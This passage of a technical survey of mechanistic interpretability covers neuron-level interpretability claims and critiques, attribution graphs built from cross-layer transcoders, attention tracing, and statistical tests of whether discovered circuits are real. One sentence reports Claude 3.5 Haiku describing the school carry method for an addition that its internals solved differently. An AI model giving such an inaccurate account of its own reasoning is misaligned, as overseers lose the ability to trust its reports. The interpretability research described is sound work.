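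In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a much broader claim in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata helped find the examples that first persuaded researchers of superposition, and now thinks those examples were misread.

Those examples came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. The best known was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes it detected a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which describes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Another example seemed to show the network storing a car feature across dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata looked again and found no later neuron that uses this combination.

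Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with the architectural improvements of later years, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the retrained network's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally interpretable. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If small networks packed unrelated concepts together for lack of room, these neurons should have been the hardest to interpret.

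This is strong evidence that a network of InceptionV1's size doesn't have to be tangled. It is weaker evidence about why the original was tangled, because the retrained network is a different one. To address this, Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and watched its least readable neurons develop. They seemed to spread from one concept into neighbouring ones, a pattern the essay calls recursive generalization. A language-model neuron, for example, began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

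For language models, the essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Better tools account for part of the difference. One tool assigned unrelated jobs to a neuron for the Titanic because it used only the preceding text and not the next word, which was "boat".

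The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it. Cammarata acknowledges this and presents the number as a rough indication.

### Testing neuron descriptions in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported more careful measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They first tested how many neurons matter on each forward pass by ablating the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts that the router had chosen. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.

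They then looked at what the remaining strong activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output in different texts, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping by causal role can put together texts that look unrelated but use a neuron for the same purpose, which grouping by topic may miss.

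AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, which the team tested in several ways:

- **Detection:** a language model that had read the description judged whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** a model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. In the range of strong activations, these predictions repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that the test could repair.
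- **Writing inputs:** a model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these tests to pass. Suppose a description correctly flags 95% of the passages on which a neuron fires and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, then a thousand passages will produce about 50 false alarms for one real case. Simulation and writing inputs are harder tests and better evidence that the descriptions capture something specific. But Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

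### Objections and replies

The first reactions were to Cammarata's essay alone. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture, and that he objected that it stretched the word "readable" too far. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far. The measurements by Tigges and colleagues are a fair reply to Potts's charge that the essay was a hunch, at least for one model. They are a weaker reply to Nanda, since a reader can accept every number and still doubt that a list of neuron descriptions amounts to understanding a model.

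The weak activations are a more technical worry. Even a 2.9% rise in loss can represent a lot of training. In the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a 4.8% rise returned the loss to its level after 27% of training. The amount of training that a given rise represents will differ in a larger model, but the weakest 92.2% of activations clearly contribute to the model's performance.

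*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the ablation on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number kept per token still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched the one expert that runs on every token. With that expert included, their model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

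These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed, because their circuit only had to preserve one choice between two verb forms, with every other neuron held at its average. Preserving all of a model's predictions is a far bigger task. Even with a good description of every neuron in a large model, a researcher could still have to explain how hundreds of thousands of them act together on each token. Cammarata accepts that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside top models, wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

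The test texts may also have been too easy. Another pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants the same tests run on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Safety researchers care most about inputs like these. Writing new inputs for a neuron extends the tests somewhat beyond ordinary text, but those inputs are designed to match the neuron's description, so they can't reveal what else makes it fire.

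Support for neurons has also come from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel writer John. It seems polysemantic judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

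### Where superposition might still occur

Superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream. In the four-layer model, 12,288 neurons all write to a stream with only 768 entries, so there is far more pressure to share space there than among the neurons. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved.

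Linsefors, who worked on VPD, also points out that it found fewer MLP components in use than the model has MLP neurons. If each neuron took part in many unrelated mechanisms, VPD should have found more components than neurons. This suggests that neurons don't each take part in many unrelated mechanisms, but VPD's important components recover so little of the model's performance that it may have missed many rarely used mechanisms.

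The best unit may depend on the part of the model, as Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, forecasts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Balsam considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already, and expects parameter decomposition to suit attention. For the residual stream, Balsam favours methods whose features can have several dimensions. In a vision model, such a feature can represent a rabbit's ears and face at different points in the same small subspace, whereas an ordinary SAE gives each feature a single direction.

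## Tracing one answer through a large model with attribution graphs

Most of the circuits described so far explain a behaviour across a set of matched prompts. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method that explains a single answer to a single prompt, without comparing it to a corrupted version. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows which learned features contributed to one output and by how much. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

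### Training a cross-layer transcoder

SAE features are hard to connect across layers because an MLP sits between one layer's features and the next layer's, and its neurons respond nonlinearly to their inputs. A transcoder avoids this problem because its features take the MLP's input and predict its output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to study the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small.

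An ordinary transcoder covers one layer. In Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at its own layer but helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is the real output of that layer's MLP, the encoder and decoder are

$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\big),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

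JumpReLU keeps a number that exceeds a threshold and turns anything else into zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\sum_\ell\lVert\hat y^\ell-y^\ell\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^\ell\rVert\,a_i^\ell\big).$$

As in an SAE, the first term penalises errors and the second penalises active features. Here $\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^\ell\rVert$ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's output vectors. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a fairly strong one, so the penalty is close to a count of active features.

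The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%. Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU.

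### The replacement model

Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model. Its most likely next token matched the original 18-layer model's on about 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest predictions.

The stand-in picks a different word from the original model half the time, so it is not good enough to explain a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model, record how far each MLP prediction is off, and add the difference back as a constant error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from that run. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't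 evidence that the two models work the same way.

### Why freezing makes the edges linear

Suppose an attention head puts 0.8 of its weight on the word "Digital", where some feature has a strength of 5. The head moves 0.8 × 5 = 4 units of that feature to a later position. If the strength doubles to 10 and the weight stays at 0.8, the head moves 8. But in the real model, the stronger feature might also raise the weight to 0.9, so the head would move 9. Freezing the attention pattern removes this change in weight. Normalisation causes the same problem because it divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, and freezing that number solves it.

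Everything between one feature and the next is now addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\big(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top}J_\ell\,W_{\mathrm{enc},t}.$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ adds up all the frozen routes from layer $\ell$ at the source's position to the target, through attention heads and along the residual stream. A feature's pre-activation, its value before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

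$$h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

Here is a made-up example for a feature that promotes the token "DAG" and has a threshold of 1.5.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Say D first" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say A second" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Say G third" | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| A feature for a different word | 2 | −0.35 | −0.7 |
| Error term | | | 0.3 |
| **Pre-activation** | | | **4.0** |

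The total exceeds the threshold, so the feature is active at 4.0. Setting "say D first" to zero lowers the total to 2.0, and the feature stays on. Reversing the sign of "say D first", from 4 to −4, lowers the total to 0 and turns the feature off. The threshold is the only nonlinear step left.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what a head carried from one word to another but not why the head attended to that word. It also omits any influence a feature has by changing where heads attend.

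### From "National Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model had to work out the acronym.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. In the example above, "say D first" supplies 2.0 of a total of 5.4, or 37%. If the "DAG" feature in turn supplies half of the input to the answer's logit, this route gives "say D first" an influence of about 0.19. With $\bar A$ as the matrix of scaled edges, the sum over routes of every length is

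$$B=\bar A+\bar A^2+\bar A^3+\dots=(I-\bar A)^{-1}-I.$$

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They measure explained behaviour with a score they call completeness, which is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from other nodes in the graph instead of from error terms or pruned nodes. This score doesn't involve ablating a circuit. On a similar acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, one of 55 scored 0.70, and one of 27 scored 0.58.

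A person then groups features that do the same job on this prompt. Three features were active on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts of the word, but all that mattered here was that it starts with D. After grouping, the graph had three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and lead to "DAG" in these steps:

1. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for saying D, A and G in the right positions.
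2. The D and A features feed a group that promotes words starting with "DA".
3. All of these feed features for "DAG", which raise the logit of that token. Features that detect an acronym beginning with N also raise it.

The word "National" had almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph can't show.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of one group of features at a time in the original model. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" group. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because they kept attention patterns frozen during these tests, which made the direct effects almost certain to agree with the graph. Only the indirect effects further along a path could prove it wrong. They also chose the range of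 layers that gave the largest effect on the answer.

Broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When the researchers disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Their responses diverged considerably over more layers, so a single link in an attribution graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

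### Recall and rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from these successes. Each case shows that a mechanism exists in Haiku, but not how common it is.

In one prompt, Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained two routes to the answer: a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, and a longer route that first identified the state as Texas. On the longer route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku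 answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step. Tracing the same question through neurons in Llama 3.1 8B revealed similar groups of neurons.

The other case is a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, though Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme on reaching the last word. These features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, by activating features for comparisons that helped produce "like".

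Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break led Haiku to write a line ending in "habit" instead. Adding a "green" feature also changed the ending, but only when the researchers added it at the line break. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

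Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for similar planning in open Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted it as planning only if a feature both caused a later word and shaped the text leading up to it. The 14-billion-parameter model met both conditions on a simple task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" made it write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final word in the larger models. But the rest of the new line suited the new rhyme no better than the original line did. These models seem to prepare a rhyme without shaping the rest of the line to fit it, so the rabbit example doesn't generalise to language models of every size.

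Attribution graphs can also contradict a model's own account of how it got an answer. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one path that estimated the sum as about 92 and another that worked out the final digit, 5, from 6 and 9. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

### Explaining where attention heads look

Sometimes a model's answer is explained entirely by where it attends. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed only that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, not why the model attended to it.

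In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. A head's score for a pair of positions, before softmax, multiplies the residual stream at one by the residual stream at the other. If features with activations $a_i$ and directions $v_i$ make up each stream, the score splits into pairs:

$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,a_j\big(v_i^{\top}W_{QK}v_j\big)+\text{bias and error terms}.$$

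Here $q$ is the position that attends and $k$ is the position it attends to. Sorting the pairs by size shows which combinations of features made the head attend to $k$. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge.

In the Sally example, some heads first copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally", which marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features that these heads attend to, Haiku predicted common aunts' names instead.

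Haiku has one set of attention heads that attend from a colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set that do so when they clash. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed its answer from "Yes" to "No". Unexpectedly, the model didn't clearly recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question.

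The extension has drawbacks. The number of paths through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To limit each edge to one layer of heads, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders. This makes edges through the MLPs nonlinear again, so those edges may hold only for one prompt. A high attention score also doesn't fully explain why a head attends to a position, because the head's weight on that position depends on the other positions' scores too. The researchers still have to work out by hand why those scores were lower.

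Another approach replaces the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced sparse attention units called Lorsa and used them to trace induction in a two-layer model. The research group OpenMOSS later combined Lorsa with transcoders to produce the attention graphs that Lin and colleagues added to Neuronpedia. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attended to fewer positions. Explaining 90% of the attribution then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. However, the resulting graph describes the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

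### Right output, wrong mechanism

A more serious problem is that a transcoder can predict an MLP's output correctly by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example. The original network computes the absolute value of each input separately, using

$$|x_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these same two features for each place in the input. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, in the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognised this input as a whole. This lets it use one active feature instead of three, but the original network has no such feature.

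The difference shows when the input changes slightly. Suppose the extra feature writes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ to each of the first three outputs. It gives the correct output of (1, 1, 1) for the input (1, 1, 1), but for (0.8, 1, 1) it gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) instead of the original's (0.8, 1, 1). Olah largely fixed this by also training the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input. Olah presents the result as preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be possible in large models.

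Cross-layer transcoders have a related weakness, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. The paper's test network checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$, making the two comparisons in its first layer and combining them in its second. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output using only first-layer features, as a lookup table from inputs to answers, while per-layer transcoders kept both steps.

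A longer write-up of the same work explains that the loss function encourages this shortcut. Once a feature is active, giving it extra output vectors adds little to the loss. Four vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another have a joint length of only 2 when joined end to end, whereas four separate features would be penalized for a total length of 4. Ameisen and colleagues had counted shorter paths as an advantage. In one example about capitals, the average path was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The shorter paths leave out some repetition, but they may also leave out real steps.

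The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different conclusions about a real model. Gemma-2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence, including the word "sell" after a list of verbs. In the per-layer graph, general features for present-tense verbs help produce the word. In the cross-layer graph, the model seems to just look it up. Adjusting the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and the same features worked in an invented licence. These results favour the per-layer account, although nobody knows the true circuit. The write-up suggests penalising each output vector separately, but a commenter who briefly tried this on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

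### Connections that hold across prompts

An attribution graph covers one prompt. In principle, the transcoder's weights could provide a map for all prompts, because part of each edge, which Ameisen and colleagues call the virtual weight, $V_{st}$, is the same for every prompt. However, this map would contain interference. Because millions of features share the residual stream, almost any two have some connection, even if they are never active together. Many of the largest virtual weights in the 18-layer model linked such pairs.

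One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features occur together:

$$V_{st}\times\frac{\mathbb E[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb E[a_t]}.$$

This removes many meaningless connections. It also gives a score of zero to a feature that always keeps another one silent, because the two are never active together. Graphs for single prompts can miss suppression in a similar way, because they normally show only active features. For example, Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names switch them off. To find these features, the researchers had to compare a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

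### Replications and work in 2026

Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, the non-profit EleutherAI and Goodfire each re-implemented attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia reports that they reproduced many of the original findings. Goodfire chose the Greater-Than task because researchers already knew much of its circuit. Its transcoder had 589,824 features and matched GPT-2 small's top token 59% of the time. Goodfire found features that promote later years, as expected, but its results were messier overall than the known circuit. One influential feature affected the answer only when the starting year ended in 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison of numbers.

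Later papers extended the method to models that read images and to image generators. Transcoder designs also improved modestly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the layers of a cross-layer transcoder share one budget of active features. Over 100 prompts, the share of influence that avoids error terms was 0.04 higher than with the same budget split into a fixed number of features per layer.

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski raised a larger challenge in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They examined 13 open per-layer transcoders and found many features that each closely copied a single MLP neuron in both input and output. In late layers, these copies accounted for over half of all feature activations.

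The other features, which didn't copy neurons, were less dependable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random seed, most features appeared in only one of them. Even with a million features each, the transcoders shared only about 22,000, close to the 20,480 they got by counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The features that didn't copy neurons also contributed almost nothing to matching the MLP's Jacobian, the test Olah had proposed.

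Transcoders still have some advantages. Some of their features respond to specific two-word phrases that almost no single neuron detects. For typical numbers of active features, graphs built from the best transcoders also passed less influence through error terms than neuron graphs did. But a feature that disappears after retraining may not be part of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend focusing on features that recur across seeds and match the original MLP's computation.

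## Testing whether a discovered circuit is the real mechanism

Every search method returns a circuit, whether or not the model works that way. Researchers therefore test the result, usually starting with faithfulness, completeness and minimality, three measures that Wang and colleagues defined for the indirect-object circuit.

### A circuit that misses a backup path

A low faithfulness score means that the circuit, run on its own, lacks something the behaviour depends on. A circuit is incomplete if much of the behaviour remains after a researcher ablates the circuit, because other parts of the model can then produce the behaviour.

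In a hypothetical model, path A normally produces the right answer. Path B does nothing while A is working, but takes over if A is removed. A researcher has found only path A.

| What the researcher runs | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 |
| Path A alone | 4.0 |
| Full model without path A | 3.6 |
| Full model without either path | 0 |

The circuit has a perfect faithfulness score of 4.0/4.0 = 1. But the model keeps 3.6/4.0 = 90% of its logit difference without the circuit, whereas removing a complete circuit would leave none of it.

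Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition of completeness. Write $F$ for the average logit difference, $M$ for the model and $C$ for the circuit. Removing any set $K$ of the circuit's parts should do the same damage to the circuit as to the model. Their incompleteness score measures the mismatch:

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|.$$

A complete circuit scores close to 0 for every choice of $K$. If $C$ and $K$ are both path A, the score is |0 − 3.6| = 3.6. If $C$ also includes path B, removing A gives a score of |3.6 − 3.6| = 0.

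Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. Removing one part at a time is not enough to test this, because the enlarged circuit still scores 4.0 without path B, so B looks useless. Wang and colleagues therefore require that for each part $v$ there is some set $K$ for which

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. With A already removed, removing B lowers the logit difference from 3.6 to 0, so B belongs in the circuit. A part that makes no difference whatever else is missing does not.

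In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. But when they removed whole groups of heads from both the model and the smaller circuit, the circuit's performance fell much more.

The 26-head circuit passed that test but failed a harder one. Its heads can form about 67 million possible sets $K$, too many to try, so the team used a greedy search to look for sets with high incompleteness scores. The highest score it found was 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not explain them.

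### Random circuits and circuits for other tasks

A large circuit might score well just because it contains so much of the model. If random circuits of the same size do as well, its score is no evidence that it is a mechanism. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested for this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) by comparing published circuits with 100 random ones, built from random paths between input and output. A circuit passed if it was more faithful than at least 90% of the random circuits, with a statistical allowance for chance. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges.

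Shi and colleagues also ran three stricter tests:

- The circuit and the model should outperform each other about equally often.
- After the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the model's.
- Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path.

Two circuits built into tiny models passed all three tests, but the indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits failed all three. About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and 50% in the Greater-Than circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness. Both circuits clearly contain real structure, but neither contains exactly the right edges.

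Comparing a circuit with circuits for other tasks is a stricter test than comparing it with random ones. Li and Subramani (2026) ran this test in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit $S$ consisted of the units selected for at least half of its examples. They then measured two properties.

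Consistency is the average share of each example's own circuit $C_i$ that also belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Specificity compares the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating other tasks' circuits. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

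$$\Delta_A^A-\operatorname*{mean}_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

A gap near zero means that any task's circuit would have done about as much damage.

| Units and attribution method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

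Circuits of heads and layers were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but hardly consistent. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B behaved much like neurons. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP layers. Listing those layers explains little about how the model adds numbers, even though it may well need them for each task.

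For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating equally many random components of the same types. These circuits would therefore pass a test against random components even though they fail to isolate the task. The attribution method also affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. For heads and layers, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

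### New prompts and new wording

A search can pick up quirks of its own prompts, so researchers should score the circuit on prompts that the search did not use. A large drop in score means the circuit fits the search prompts better than it fits the behaviour. Geng and colleagues ran this test on published circuits, replacing all activations outside each circuit with activations from other prompts. The indirect-object circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99% of held-out prompts, but the circuit for Python docstrings did so on only 34%. The researchers who found the docstring circuit had instead copied its clean activations into a corrupted run, which lets information through edges outside the circuit.

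A more demanding check is to repeat the whole search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with bootstrap resampling: they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared the resulting edge sets with the Jaccard index,

$$J(E_1,E_2)=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|},$$

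which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The average was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 edges with that overlap share about 72 of them. The team tentatively suggests 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which would mean sharing about 89.

Some of this instability comes from the scoring method. EAP-IG gives each step's gradient equal weight, even when most of the activation's change happens in one step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1.8 and then to 2, with gradients of 1 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 2 × 0.5 = 1. Weighting each gradient by the change in that step gives 1.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.8. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces a search method that uses this weighting. Across new samples, its circuits overlapped with one another at least as much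 as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

Better scoring does not help if the model uses different mechanisms for different wordings of the same task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that sentence templates for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, they patched a circuit found on another sentence, which should have encouraged plural verbs, and the model shifted towards singular ones. Méloux and colleagues had found a much milder effect, with an average overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, but they did not paraphrase the agreement task.

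Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits still work when the syntax, complexity or subject matter changes but the task stays the same. They wrote 32 such variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried it on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit's faithfulness was lower than that of the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise.

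Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. These totals mostly describe entity binding, which supplied 101 of the pairs. In this task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them. In Qwen, a circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. For the task of continuing a repeated sequence, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs.

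A one-way transfer may mean that one circuit contains the other, so the seven complete failures are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues also showed that a single search can hide separate mechanisms. In Llama, a circuit found on addition prompts had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Almost all its edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits. High faithfulness on a varied dataset therefore doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism throughout. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their attribution scores, then searching for a circuit in each group.

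### Other ablations, other averages and other seeds

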